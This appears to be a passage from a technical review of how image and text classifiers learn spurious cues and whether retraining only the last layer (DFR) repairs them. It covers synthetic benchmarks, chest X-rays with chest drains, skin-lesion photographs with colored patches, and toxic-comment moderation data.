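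At 95% and 99%, the decoded worst-group accuracy nearly matched that of a network trained and tested on the bottom half alone, even for cars and trucks. At 100%, the networks' own predictions had a worst-group accuracy of 0% in all three versions because they always followed the digit. The new last layer still did well on sevens and nines and on coats and dresses, but it did poorly on cars and trucks.

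But high decoding accuracy doesn't prove that the network learned the core feature. A network trained only to tell zeros from ones has learned to detect strokes and curves, and those detectors might also separate a seven from a nine. To check this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on the top digit alone, then fitted a new last layer to the features these networks computed from complete images. The table compares this control with networks trained on complete images in which the top digit always matched the label.

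| Bottom half | Decoding accuracy, features trained on the top digit alone | Decoding accuracy, features trained on complete images |
|---|---|---|
| Seven or nine | 92.5% | 99% |
| Coat or dress | 92.1% | similar to the control |
| Car or truck | 61.4% | similar to the control |

Features from a network that had never trained on clothes separate coats from dresses 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At 100% cue strength, only the sevens and nines give clear evidence that the network learned the core feature from the stacked images. Coats and dresses can also be decoded from the network's features, but training on them did not measurably improve the decoding.

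Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that the core feature can be decoded if the cue is imperfect or if the gap in difficulty is smaller than between digits and CIFAR photographs. This is accurate for decoding, but only one of the two easier datasets supports the second condition as a claim about learning. The first condition has stronger evidence, since decoding beat the control in all three versions with the cue at 95% and 99%.

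The distinction matters for predicting whether the repair will work elsewhere, because features learned from the cue help only when the two tasks need similar detectors. Telling cars from trucks evidently requires different detectors from telling zeros from ones. The distinction may not matter to someone who only wants a working classifier, since a last layer that separates coats from dresses is useful wherever its features came from.

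### Colored digits

ColorMNIST shows in more detail how the result changes with the strength of the cue. The task has five classes, each made up of two digits, such as 0 and 1, and each with its own usual color. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small network for five epochs at each cue strength and then applied DFR.

| Share of digits in the usual color | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary training | Worst-group accuracy after DFR |
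|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

A network trained with no link between color and class reached 94.5%. DFR comes within three points of that at cue strengths up to 95%, even though ordinary training has by then lost more than half its worst-group accuracy. The features themselves seem to get worse mainly between cue strengths of 95% and 99.5%.

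The swan example would lead us to expect the 0% at 99.5% if color is right more often than this small network classifies the digit correctly, which is likely.

The 77.3% in the last row is harder to interpret. Guessing among five classes would give 20%, so the representation clearly contains a good deal of information about the digits. But Kirichenko and colleagues report no control for ColorMNIST like the one for Dominoes, in which a network learns only the cue. Some of the 77.3% may come from general-purpose features that capture something about the digit's shape, even if the network hasn't learned to classify digits.

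### Features that training suppresses

Two years before DFR, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) used decoding tests in *What shapes feature representations?* and reached a more pessimistic result. They generated images of shapes with different textures and colors, and compared what a linear classifier could decode from networks before and after training. Even from untrained networks, the classifier could decode all three properties well above chance, with color the easiest, then shape, then texture.

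When two of these properties both predicted the label perfectly, training favored the one that was easier to decode from the untrained network. The other sometimes became harder to decode than it was before training. In AlexNet, an older image network, this happened to shape when it was paired with color, and to texture when it was paired with shape.

Their second experiment tested whether networks rely more on a reliable feature or an easy one. The inputs were strings of 32 ones and zeros. The first half held an easy feature that a single linear layer can compute, and the second half held a harder one that requires an XOR, an "either but not both" rule that no weighted sum of the inputs can express. The harder feature matched the label 90% of the time, and the researchers varied the reliability of the easier one. The network relied more on the easier feature even when it matched the label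 only 80% of the time. The harder feature could be reliably decoded only when the network was using it. Nonlinear decoders did hardly any better, so the feature wasn't simply encoded in a form that a linear layer couldn't read.

This finding is consistent with that of Kirichenko and colleagues because the two groups tested different conditions. In Hermann and Lampinen's first experiment, both competing features were perfect predictors, as in the 100% setting in Dominoes, where Kirichenko and colleagues also found little learning of the harder photographs. When Hermann and Lampinen made only one feature perfectly reliable and let the other agree with it at most 90% of the time, training always strengthened the reliable one. That agrees with the Dominoes results at 95% and 99%.

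The harder feature in the XOR experiment was also less reliable. It gave the wrong label for 10% of examples, whereas the bottom half of a Dominoes image always determines the label. A network that learns the bottom half can therefore correctly classify every exception to the digit rule. The XOR experiment was also small, with only 256 training examples.

The two groups also compare decodability against different baselines. Hermann and Lampinen call a feature suppressed if it is less decodable than in an untrained network, and note that suppressed features often remain partly decodable. Kirichenko and colleagues compare decoding accuracy with the best accuracy a network could reach. A feature could therefore become slightly less decodable during training and still be good enough for DFR.

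Kirichenko and colleagues accept that training can suppress a useful feature in constructed examples, but argue that networks represent the core feature well in many practical cases. The Dominoes images are about as artificial as the colored shapes, so support for the claim about practical cases has to come from the photographs and text datasets.

### How a learned cue slows the core feature

Why should it matter so much whether the cue is right 99% or 100% of the time? Much of the answer lies in how a network learns from its errors. With the usual loss for classification, an example changes the network in proportion to the probability that the network still gives to the wrong label. Once the network can classify an example confidently by its cue, that example has little left to teach it about the core feature. The name for this effect, gradient starvation, comes from *On the Learning Dynamics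 of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which showed that frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. (The gradient is the direction and size of the change that an example calls for.)

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, calculated the size of the slowdown in a simplified case. Let the cue match the label in a share $\lambda$ of the training examples, and suppose the network has learned to use the cue as well as possible but knows nothing yet about the core feature. It then gives probability $\lambda$ to the label that the cue suggests. On the examples where the cue is right, the probability left for the wrong label is $1-\lambda$. On the rest, it is $\lambda$. The average push toward learning the core feature is therefore

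$$\lambda(1-\lambda) + (1-\lambda)\lambda = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)$$

Without a useful cue, the network would start by giving each label a probability of one half, and the push would be $\tfrac{1}{2}$. Dividing the push with the cue by the push without it gives a slowdown factor of $4\lambda(1-\lambda)$. At a cue strength of $\lambda = 80\%$, the network starts learning the core feature at 64% of the speed it would have without the cue. This drops to 19% at a cue strength of 95%, 4% at 99%, and zero at 100%.

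The two terms in the sum are equal, so the few examples that break the pattern contribute as much to learning the core feature as all the others together. This fits the Dominoes results. With a cue strength of 99%, the network learns the bottom half slowly, but Kirichenko and colleagues trained for 500 epochs. With 100%, the push to learn the bottom half shrinks toward zero as the network grows more confident in the digit. A core feature that is nearly as easy as the cue might still be learned before then, which could explain the sevens and nines. On ColorMNIST, five epochs may have been too few for the slow learning at 99.5% to make much difference.

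The optimal score based on the cue alone is the log-odds $\ln\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the cue strength. When $\lambda$ is 95%, this is 2.94, the same as the weight for color in the swan example.

*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the effect with points on a plane. When no straight line separated the two classes, a network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After the researchers moved the points slightly so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimizer and several standard ways of preventing overfitting didn't change this, but a penalty on large scores did, because it stopped the network from becoming so confident based on one feature.

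They also prove a general version for two features whose learning is linked. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the strengths of the features in the training data, with $s_1$ the larger, and $z_2^*$ is the trained network's response to the weaker one, then

$$\frac{d z_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0$$

Making the strong feature stronger lowers the network's final response to the weak one. The proof applies to extremely wide networks, whose internal features hardly change during training. It therefore describes what the output comes to rely on and can't establish that an ordinary network's representation lacks a feature.

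### Learning late, and keeping the cue

Qiu and colleagues trained small networks on strings of +1s and −1s to watch the representation change. The core feature and the cue were both parities, each the product of a chosen set of entries. A parity of ten entries is far harder to learn than a parity of four, so they could set the difficulty of each feature precisely. The networks received fresh examples throughout training.

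Easier cues and stronger correlations both delayed learning of the core feature. The delay was small up to a certain cue strength, then rose steeply. Even a cue almost as complex as the core feature slowed learning noticeably. With unlimited data, the networks eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even at a cue strength of 99%. With limited data, slower learning led to worse final performance. An imperfect cue therefore mostly delays the core feature, but on a small dataset, training may end or the network may memorize the examples where the cue fails before it learns the core feature.

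In these networks, some neurons specialized in the cue and others in the core feature. Refitting the last layer on balanced data worked mainly by lowering the weights on the cue neurons. In image networks, where it is harder to say what a neuron does, Qiu and colleagues fitted one last layer to predict the core feature and another to predict the cue. Very few neurons had large weights in both. If this holds generally, it explains why refitting only the last layer can be so effective.

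The cue neurons remained after the network had learned the core feature. A strong cue stayed decodable and kept its weight in the last layer through long training, even with a penalty on large weights, while a cue with a strength of around 60% gradually faded. Qiu and colleagues explain the persistence with a formula for the loss of a network that has learned both features. By that formula, at a cue strength of 95%, the cue's best contribution to the score starts at 2.94 and falls only to about half of that as the network becomes nearly certain of the core feature. Ordinary training doesn't remove the cue because it still slightly improves the network's confidence.

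The order of learning also depends on the type of function. With parities, the networks learned the cue first and the core feature much later. With functions that networks learn in small steps, from simple parts to complex ones, both features developed at the same time. This simultaneous learning is a problem for repair methods that use a network's early mistakes to guess which examples belong to minority groups. On this data, the guesses were poor and the repair did not improve worst-group accuracy.

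Newer theory supports the slowdown but leaves open when the core feature is eventually learned. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, again for very wide networks, that the cue is the faster of the two early in training if

$$\beta^s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c$$

where $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ are the strengths of the cue and the core feature, and $\alpha$ reflects how consistently the cue goes with the label. If $\alpha$ is 0.95, the cue has to be about 11% stronger than the core feature to get ahead. Measuring such strengths in real images is another matter. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) points out that existing notions of simplicity leave it unclear what makes one feature of a natural image easier than another.

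Whether DFR works depends on the network learning both features, so knowing which one it learns first isn't enough to predict the result. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026), which analyzes a network with an XOR core feature and a linear cue, still describes the assumption that both are learned as lacking theoretical justification. For a real dataset, fitting a last layer to balanced data and measuring its accuracy is a better guide to whether DFR will work than any of these formulas.

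### When the label is noisier than the cue

In Dominoes and Waterbirds, the core feature always gives the right label. Real labels contain mistakes, and some cases are ambiguous. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, show that such noise can damage the features even if the core feature is no harder to learn than the cue. In their model, the label $y$ is a linear function of the core feature $x_1$ plus noise, and the cue $x_2$ is a function of the label plus noise:

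$$y = x_1\beta + \epsilon_{\text{core}}, \qquad x_2 = y\gamma + \epsilon_{\text{cue}}$$

Here $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are fixed unit vectors. After deployment, the cue consists only of its noise, $\epsilon_{\text{cue}}$, and no longer depends on the label. The core and cue noises have typical sizes $\eta_{\text{core}}$ and $\eta_{\text{cue}}$.

A network that minimizes its training loss uses both features, because their errors are independent and partly cancel. The best share of weight for the core feature is

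$$\alpha = \frac{\eta_{\text{cue}}^2}{\eta_{\text{core}}^2 + \eta_{\text{cue}}^2}$$

Suppose the representation has a single entry, which holds this mixture. If the cue's noise is twice the size of the core noise, $\alpha$ is 0.8, so the entry is 0.8 parts core feature and 0.2 parts cue. To recover the core feature at full size, a new last layer multiplies the entry by 1.25, which leaves the cue's noise at a quarter of its original size. If the core noise is instead twice the size of the cue's noise, $\alpha$ is 0.2. The last layer must then multiply the entry by 5, which raises the cue's noise to four times its original size. A smaller multiplier would amplify the noise less but also capture less of the core feature. No weight can remove the cue while keeping the core feature, because the representation has already mixed the two.

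For a two-layer linear network with unlimited data, Ye and colleagues prove that if the core noise is smaller than the cue noise, the error after retraining approaches at most

$$1 + \frac{\eta_{\text{core}}^2}{\eta_{\text{cue}}^2}$$

times the lowest possible error. This is always less than twice the minimum. If the core noise is larger, the guarantee no longer holds, and the error can grow in proportion to the same ratio.

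They tested this by flipping labels at random, starting from networks pretrained on ImageNet. On a version of Dominoes with CIFAR photographs as the core feature, they varied core noise and cue noise from 0% to 20% and compared decoding accuracy before and after ordinary training. Training raised accuracy by 6.7 points when core noise was lower than cue noise. As core noise rose relative to cue noise, the gain shrank and became a loss of up to 12 points. On Waterbirds, where the background points to the wrong class 5% of the time, training was already harmful when they flipped 6% of the labels.

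By this measure the swan classifier is in the bad region too, since shape is wrong 10% of the time and color 5%. Retraining repaired it completely only because shape and color had separate entries in the example.

However, low noise in the core feature does not guarantee that a nonlinear network will favor it. In Hermann and Lampinen's XOR experiment, the harder feature was wrong 10% of the time and the easier one 20%, but the network still favored the easier one. The linear model cannot represent one feature being harder to compute than another, so noise and difficulty need separate attention.

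The linear model and the parity experiments also differ in how networks store the two features. Ye and colleagues assume a representation with far fewer entries than the input, and their lower bound depends on the two features being mixed in it. Qiu and colleagues found mostly separate neurons for the two features, so a new last layer can reduce the weight on the spurious ones. The additive scores on Waterbirds are consistent with both accounts, because a linear mixture also produces them.

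As a remedy, Ye and colleagues propose extracting some features from the pretrained network without using the labels, freezing them, and training the rest as usual. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds after last-layer retraining. These figures can't be compared with those for DFR above, because the groups here depend only on the background.

| Features | No wrong labels | 10% wrong labels |
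|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.0% | 87.6% |
| One quarter frozen, the rest trained | 94.5% | 92.4% |
| All frozen | 93.2% | 93.1% |

With clean labels, training improves on the pretrained features by about two points. With 10% of the labels wrong, leaving the pretrained features unchanged works better than ordinary training and slightly better than the proposed mixture. On this dataset, the mixture helps mainly by preserving what the network learned from ImageNet.

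## Chest X-rays and satellite images: whether the finding holds on harder data

In pneumothorax, air gets between the lung and the chest wall, and the lung collapses. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. In CXR-14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, most images labeled as pneumothorax show a drain. A classifier that detects drains rather than the collapsed lung itself therefore finds patients whom doctors have already diagnosed.

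In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues discovered the problem when a radiologist reviewed the mistakes of a network trained on the collection. Many of the collapsed lungs it had missed were in images without drains. The radiologist then found drains in 80% of the test set's collapsed lungs. The network's AUC, the probability that it scores a random image with the condition higher than a random image without it, was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain, 0.77 for those without and 0.87 overall. Guessing gives 0.5. An untreated collapsed lung can be fatal and a treated one is usually harmless, so the overall figure hid poor performance on the patients who most needed a diagnosis.

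Labeling errors may account for part of the gap. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that the labels come from radiologists' written reports and that nobody verified them image by image. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues thought the labels were more reliable for images with drains. But separate evidence suggests that classifiers rely on drains. In *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), a classifier trained on CheXpert, another X-ray collection, detected collapsed lungs significantly better in one sex than in the other. When the researchers balanced the data for the presence of drains, the difference was no longer significant.

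Drains are also prominent in the classifier's representation. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered the representations of the collapsed-lung images without using the drain labels. Drains appeared in 84% of the images in a cluster with few errors and 17% of the images in one with many errors.

### Comparing features instead of classifiers

Izmailov and colleagues fitted new last layers on six datasets, including CXR-14, to compare the features from ordinary and specialized training.

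They trained networks in four ways: ordinary training, equal weight for each class, equal weight for each group, and group DRO. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO. With new last layers, the figures were 91.1% and 90.0%. The table shows the same comparison for five of the datasets. The specialized method in the table is group DRO with early stopping, except on CXR-14, where the training X-rays have no drain labels and the researchers could only equalize the classes.

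| Dataset | Ordinary training, before and after retraining | Specialized training, before and after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.8% → 91.1% | 90.6% → 90.0% |
| CelebA | 44.0% → 89.4% | 90.6% → 91.1% |
| MultiNLI | 67.5% → 72.6% | 73.5% → 73.3% |
| FMOW satellite images | 31.4% → 41.6% | 33.1% → 42.5% |
| CXR-14 (worst-group AUC) | 0.688 → 0.716 | 0.713 → 0.725 |

Group DRO's advantage also depends on when training stops. Without early stopping, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 68.5%, no better than with ordinary training, but training a new last layer raised it to 88.2%. Late in training, the network evidently gives more weight to the background while keeping most of what it has learned about birds.

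### Satellite images

FMOW is a collection of satellite images in 62 classes of building or land use. The groups are five world regions, and worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in the region where the classifier does worst. Europe supplies 45% of the training images, and Africa and Oceania about 2% each. Izmailov and colleagues wanted the classifier to do well in regions with few training images, not to stop it from using the region. This is a different problem from getting a classifier to ignore the background behind a bird.

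Retraining raised worst-group accuracy by ten points, but balancing the regions may not be the main reason. The training images date from before 2016 and the validation and test images from 2016 and 2017, so a last layer fitted to validation images also adapts to newer images. Izmailov and colleagues give this explanation for why retraining helped group DRO on FMOW but hardly changed the best group DRO networks on the other datasets. Fitting another last layer to the validation images in their natural proportions would show how much of the gain comes from balance.

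The retrained accuracy may also understate what the representation contains, because there are few images per class for retraining. The smallest region has 693 validation images, so a balanced set has 3,465, or about 56 per class. Waterbirds has fewer balanced images, but they cover only two classes.

### X-rays without a balanced set

A balanced set for CXR-14 would need X-rays that show a drain but no collapsed lung. Izmailov and colleagues had none, and as far as they knew the collection contained none. *Slicing Through Bias* gives another possible reason they had none, that only images with a collapsed lung had drain annotations. Some of the other images may show unmarked drains.

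The researchers therefore fitted the new last layer to all the validation images without balancing them. These were 10,714 images without a collapsed lung, 204 with a collapsed lung but no drain, and 300 with both. A drain still predicts the label in this set, so a last layer fitted to it will probably keep using drains, as the swan classifier keeps using color when we refit it to more pictures of the original kind.

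Izmailov and colleagues found that retraining the last layer often failed to improve X-ray networks, and suggested that the original last layer already weights the features correctly. That may be true for predicting the labels in this data, where drains are a useful cue. But it doesn't show whether a last layer that ignored drains would do better on untreated patients.

After retraining, the AUC is 0.716, so a random collapsed lung in the harder group still scores lower than a random image without the condition about 28% of the time. This could be because the features are poor, the labels are wrong, or the last layer still gives drains too much weight. Ye and colleagues' work on label noise gives some reason to suspect the features. In their experiments, networks mixed the spurious cue into the representation when the cue was easy to see and the labels were unreliable, and both conditions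 hold here, with drains as the cue.

Part of the finding holds on both harder datasets, where specialized training still produced features barely better than those from ordinary training. There is much less evidence that the networks represented the core feature well and merely gave it too little weight.

### Pretraining and ordinary accuracy

Izmailov and colleagues also trained 78 models each on Waterbirds and CelebA and 40 each on FMOW and CXR-14, with many architectures and kinds of pretraining. On every dataset except CXR-14, worst-group accuracy after retraining rose almost linearly with a model's ordinary accuracy.

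Before retraining, mean accuracy and worst-group accuracy were less closely related. Many Waterbirds models had a worst-group accuracy of around 20% whatever their mean accuracy. On CelebA, the model with the best worst-group accuracy, at 51%, was not the one with the best mean accuracy. Someone who plans to retrain the last layer can therefore choose a network by its mean accuracy and ignore its initial failures on minority groups, though this doesn't work on the X-rays, where the choice could matter most.

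The best results came from ConvNext, a 2022 convolutional network pretrained on a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 categories. With ordinary training followed by a new last layer, it reached 97.2% on Waterbirds, 92.2% on CelebA and 50.6% on FMOW. Vision transformers had no advantage over convolutional networks of similar ordinary accuracy.

But for Waterbirds, this again reflects pretraining more than learning from biased data. One ConvNext model reached 94.0% with a new last layer before any training on Waterbirds, and 94.3% afterward. The larger ImageNet includes many of the same kinds of bird. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds should not be a main measure of how well a method learns features.

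FMOW and CXR-14 are more informative tests because features learned from ordinary photographs are less useful for satellite images and X-rays. Training on each dataset improved every model's result after retraining. The networks therefore learned useful features from data with unequal or misleading groups, even if those features fell short of what the task needs. Pretraining still mattered, since on FMOW a ResNet-50 that started from random weights did much worse than pretrained ones. Pretraining without labels worked nearly as well as pretraining with them.

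Methods meant to prevent overfitting had less effect on the features. On CelebA, training without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, gave the lowest worst-group accuracy before retraining but the highest afterward. Some ways of altering the training images were harmful. MixUp, which blends pairs of images, reduced post-retraining accuracy on FMOW from 42% to 30%, perhaps because blending destroys the fine detail in satellite images.

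### The cue stays in the representation

Izmailov and colleagues fitted a second classifier to predict the spurious cue from the same representation. On Waterbirds, it identified the background with a worst-group accuracy of about 91%, so features that can support excellent bird classification also represent the background very well. Training had no clear effect on how easily the cue could be decoded on Waterbirds and FMOW, but on CelebA, gender became harder to decode in many of the models.

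In MultiNLI, the sentence-pair task where negation words are the cue, training strengthened both features in all four language models tested. For BERT-Base, the worst-group accuracy of a fitted classifier rose from 37.4% to 73.8% for the core feature, the relationship between the sentences, and from 69.9% to 83.6% for the presence of a negation word. A network can evidently learn the core feature without losing the cue. The strongest model, DeBERTa-Large, had the highest accuracy on the core feature (84.8%) and the lowest on the cue (68.3%).

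The spurious cue can still be decoded from the model's features after last-layer retraining. Whether the retrained classifier still uses the cue therefore depends on the new weights and on how well they can separate it from the core feature.

### Skin photographs with colored patches

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested whether a retrained medical classifier still relied on a spurious cue. They used 17,881 benign and 2,513 malignant photographs of skin lesions from the ISIC archive. Nearly half of the benign photographs show a colored patch on the skin, and none of the malignant ones do. To get malignant examples with patches, they digitally pasted patches onto 60 malignant images in the validation set and 479 in the test set. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 in the ordinary way and then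 applied DFR with a balanced set of 240 images.

| Group | Ordinary training | After DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, real patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report that accuracy on the worst group rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but they track the group that was worst before retraining. After retraining, the worst group was benign lesions without a patch, so worst-group accuracy by the usual definition rose only to 77.7%. The classifier wrongly called 22% of these lesions malignant, up from 6%.

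Much of this change may have little to do with patches. Only 12% of the training images were malignant, compared with half of the balanced set, so retraining on the balanced set would make the classifier answer "malignant" more often even if no image had a patch. Among images without patches, the average of the benign and malignant accuracies rose only from 79.3% to 81.8%, so the new last layer seems mostly to have replaced errors on malignant images with errors on benign ones.

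The results for pasted patches are also odd, because the original classifier was practically as accurate with them as without them. If it had treated any patch as a sign of a benign lesion, pasting one onto a malignant image should have made it miss more cancers. It may have relied on patches less than the researchers assumed, or the pasted patches may not have looked enough like real ones.

After retraining, the classifier was far more accurate on images with patches than on images without them, although a patch gives no information about whether a lesion is cancerous. This is probably because it learned to tell pasted patches, which were always on malignant lesions, from real ones, which were always on benign lesions. The benign photographs with patches might also differ from the rest in some other way. In either case, a dataset with nominally balanced groups can contain a new cue if one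 of those groups is artificial.

### Neurons that respond to both features

Le and colleagues examined the classifier with class activation maps. Each entry of a ResNet-50's representation averages a neuron's activity over a grid of positions in the image. Summing these grids with the last layer's weights shows which regions add most to the score. In some photographs, retraining moved the emphasis from the patch to the lesion. In others, the lesion became more prominent but the patch still contributed.

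Maps of single neurons suggest why. Some neurons responded mainly to patches or other irrelevant areas, and DFR set their weights to zero. Others responded to the lesion even with a patch beside it, and DFR gave some of these large weights. But DFR also kept some neurons that responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. Changing such a neuron's weight scales both responses together, so the last layer could at best cancel the response to the patch using other neurons.

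DFR set 65% of the weights to zero on Waterbirds and 96% on the skin photographs, which left the skin classifier with about 80 of the 2,048 entries. The L1 penalty also removes entries when there are too few images to show that they are useful, so discarding this many doesn't prove that the cue is gone.

Qiu and colleagues found very few mixed neurons in their image networks. The skin photographs show that such neurons exist, but not how common they are or how much they affect the decision. Le and colleagues give a few examples of them, caution against generalizing to other datasets, and acknowledge that activation maps may be inaccurate. A neuron's activity at one position also depends on a wide area around it, so a bright spot on a patch is weaker evidence than a change in the score after removing the patch.

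### Drawing on earlier layers

If a network's last layer mixes or loses useful attributes, an earlier layer may still have them. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) address the possible loss in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*. After ordinary training, they join the features from all layers into one long vector and fit a linear classifier to balanced data, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features toward zero. They then fit a final classifier to only the features with the largest weights.

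| Dataset | DFR, worst group | All layers, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 86.0% | 88.6% |
| HAM10000 skin images | 67.3% | 69.7% |
| Waterbirds | 92.8% | 90.9% |

The gains are small and uncertain. On HAM10000, the improvement of 2.4 points is about the size of the variation between runs. On CelebA, the all-layer method beat ordinary DFR in this comparison but only matched the 88.3% that Kirichenko and colleagues reported for DFR. Most of the selected features came from late layers. When the researchers selected features using unbalanced data, more came from early layers, and they suggest that strong cues are easier to find there.

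On these datasets, most of the information a linear classifier can use seems to remain until near the end of the network, though networks may still discard useful attributes. The texture results support that concern better, because retraining the whole network recovered far more shape information than retraining the last layer.

### Why worst-group accuracy doesn't settle the question

Suppose we refit the swan classifier to pictures in which color matches the label 88% of the time. The weight for color falls from 2.94 to about 2.00, while the weight for shape stays at 2.20. Because shape now has the larger weight, it decides every answer, and the classifier is 90% accurate in every group, as it would be if color had no weight. But its confidence is 98% when shape and color agree and only 55% when they conflict. If a blurred photograph gave a shape reading half as strong, shape would contribute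 only 1.10 and color would decide the answer again.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, derive a formula that makes the same point for larger representations. They assume that each group forms a bell-shaped cluster, that all the clusters have the same spread, and that the cue almost always matches the label in training. Let $\Delta_{\text{cue}}$ be the difference between the average representations of two groups with the same label but different cues, and $\Delta_{\text{core}}$ the difference between two groups with the same cue but different labels. In the usual case, where the minority groups do worst, the worst-group error is

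$$\Phi\left(\frac{w \cdot \Delta_{\text{cue}}}{2s} - \frac{w \cdot \Delta_{\text{core}}}{2s}\right)$$

where $w$ is the last layer's weights, $s$ is the spread of the scores within a group, and $\Phi(t)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $t$. The error depends only on the difference between the two terms. If changing the cue moves the score by one spread and changing the core feature moves it by five, the error is $\Phi(-2)$, or 2.3%. A classifier that ignores the cue and moves by four spreads for the core feature has the same error. Worst-group accuracy can't tell them apart.

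Comparing groups with the same label is more revealing. In the Waterbirds results of Le and colleagues, the retrained classifier was right on 95.6% of landbirds on land and 91.3% of landbirds on water, and on 95.1% of waterbirds on water and 92.6% of waterbirds on land. These gaps were 13 and 24 points before retraining. They are now much smaller, but the background still seems to affect the classifier's answers.

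A better test changes only the cue in an image and compares the scores. Because the last layer is linear, the change in score is

$$\text{score}(x') - \text{score}(x) = w \cdot \left(r(x') - r(x)\right)$$

where $x$ is the original image, $x'$ is the edited one and $r$ is the representation. For birds, this means placing the same bird on both backgrounds. For skin lesions, it means adding patches to some images and removing real ones from others, so that signs of editing don't give away the label. Comparing scores as well as answers also reveals a cue that changes only the classifier's confidence. The test needs a control edit, such as altering an equally large area of bare skin, because an unfamiliar edit can change the score even if the classifier doesn't use the cue.

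In a similar test, Kirichenko and colleagues swapped the backgrounds of ImageNet pictures, and some of the retrained classifier's answers still changed with the background.

The test is harder to run on chest X-rays. Comparing a patient's images from before and after treatment doesn't isolate the effect of the drain, because the lung changes too. Researchers would have to edit drains in or out convincingly, or find enough X-rays of patients who have a drain but no collapsed lung.

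### Changing the representation itself

If the representation mixes the cue with the core feature, the remedy has to change the representation itself. SCER, the method Park and colleagues propose, builds on group DRO and trains the whole network. At each step it computes the average representation of every group and adds two terms to the loss. One penalizes last-layer weights that align with differences between cues, and the other rewards weights that align with differences between labels. Both terms also affect the representation, because the network can reduce the loss by moving groups with the same label closer together. The formula above motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that it works, partly because the loss ignores the sign of each difference.

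The table gives worst-group accuracy from their comparison with DFR. MetaShift contains photographs of cats and dogs, with indoor and outdoor backgrounds as the cue. CivilComments contains online comments labeled as toxic or not.

| Dataset | DFR | SCER |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 91.0% | 91.2% |
| CelebA | 90.4% | 91.4% |
| MetaShift | 85.4% | 86.7% |
| ColorMNIST | 67.3% | 73.6% |
| MultiNLI | 68.5% | 76.8% |
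| CivilComments | 69.6% | 74.0% |

SCER is ahead on all six, but only slightly on the photographs. Its lead is larger on text, though part of that lead depends on which DFR results are used. With the results Kirichenko and colleagues reported, the gap on MultiNLI shrinks from eight points to two, and DFR is ahead on Waterbirds. ElRep, another 2025 method that acts on the representation, penalizes the representation's overall size. In the same comparison, it matched SCER on CelebA but fell below DFR on Waterbirds and MultiNLI.

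The ColorMNIST result is the most interesting for the question of mixed features because the core feature is noisier than the cue. In this version, 25% of the labels are wrong, so even a model that recognized every digit would score about 75%, while color disagrees with the label only 20% of the time. Ye and colleagues expect ordinary training to damage the representation when the core feature is the noisier one. DFR falls well short of the 75% ceiling, and SCER comes close to it.

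Like group DRO, SCER needs a group label for every training image. Park and colleagues report that a step of SCER takes about as long as a step of DFR, but someone who already has a trained network can apply DFR without retraining the network.

They also argue that DFR fails completely when ordinary training can't capture the core feature, for example when minority groups are missing from the training data. In such a test on ColorMNIST, SCER scored 59.6% against 44.1% for group DRO, but the comparison didn't include DFR. DFR still worked well on Waterbirds and CelebA when Kirichenko and colleagues held out the minority groups, so a missing group is not enough to make it fail, at least when the network starts from good pretrained features.

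It is unclear how much of SCER's advantage comes from better features. Park and colleagues show plots in which Waterbirds images cluster by bird instead of by background, and maps that highlight the birds. But SCER also changes the last layer directly, and Izmailov and colleagues found that most of group DRO's advantage came from that layer. Fitting new last layers to SCER's network and to an ordinary one, on the same balanced images, would separate the two effects. On Waterbirds, at least, starting from a better network matters more than either method, since ConvNext reached 97.2% with ordinary training and a new last layer.

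## Toxic comments: repairing a moderation classifier cheaply

CivilComments is the closest of the standard datasets for spurious cues to a safety classifier that a company might run. The task is to decide whether an online comment is toxic, and the cue is whether the comment mentions a group of people, such as women or Muslims. Fitting a new last layer takes very little compute and makes the classifier considerably better on the group of comments where it does worst. But most of that gain may come from fitting the layer to as many toxic comments as harmless ones, and have little to do with the cue.

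### The comments and the two kinds of error

Each comment has a toxicity label and eight identity labels, which record whether it mentions men, women, LGBT people, black people, white people, Christians, Muslims or another religion. Pooling the eight into a single yes-or-no cue gives four groups:

| Group | Training comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, no identity mentioned | 148,186 | 55.1% |
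| Harmless, identity mentioned | 90,337 | 33.6% |
| Toxic, no identity mentioned | 12,731 | 4.7% |
| Toxic, identity mentioned | 17,784 | 6.6% |

The labels for comments are less clear-cut than labels for the kind of bird in a photograph. Among the examples that Kirichenko and colleagues print, one comment labeled toxic reads "That sounds like something a white person would say." Another, labeled harmless, counts as mentioning men because it is about straw men.

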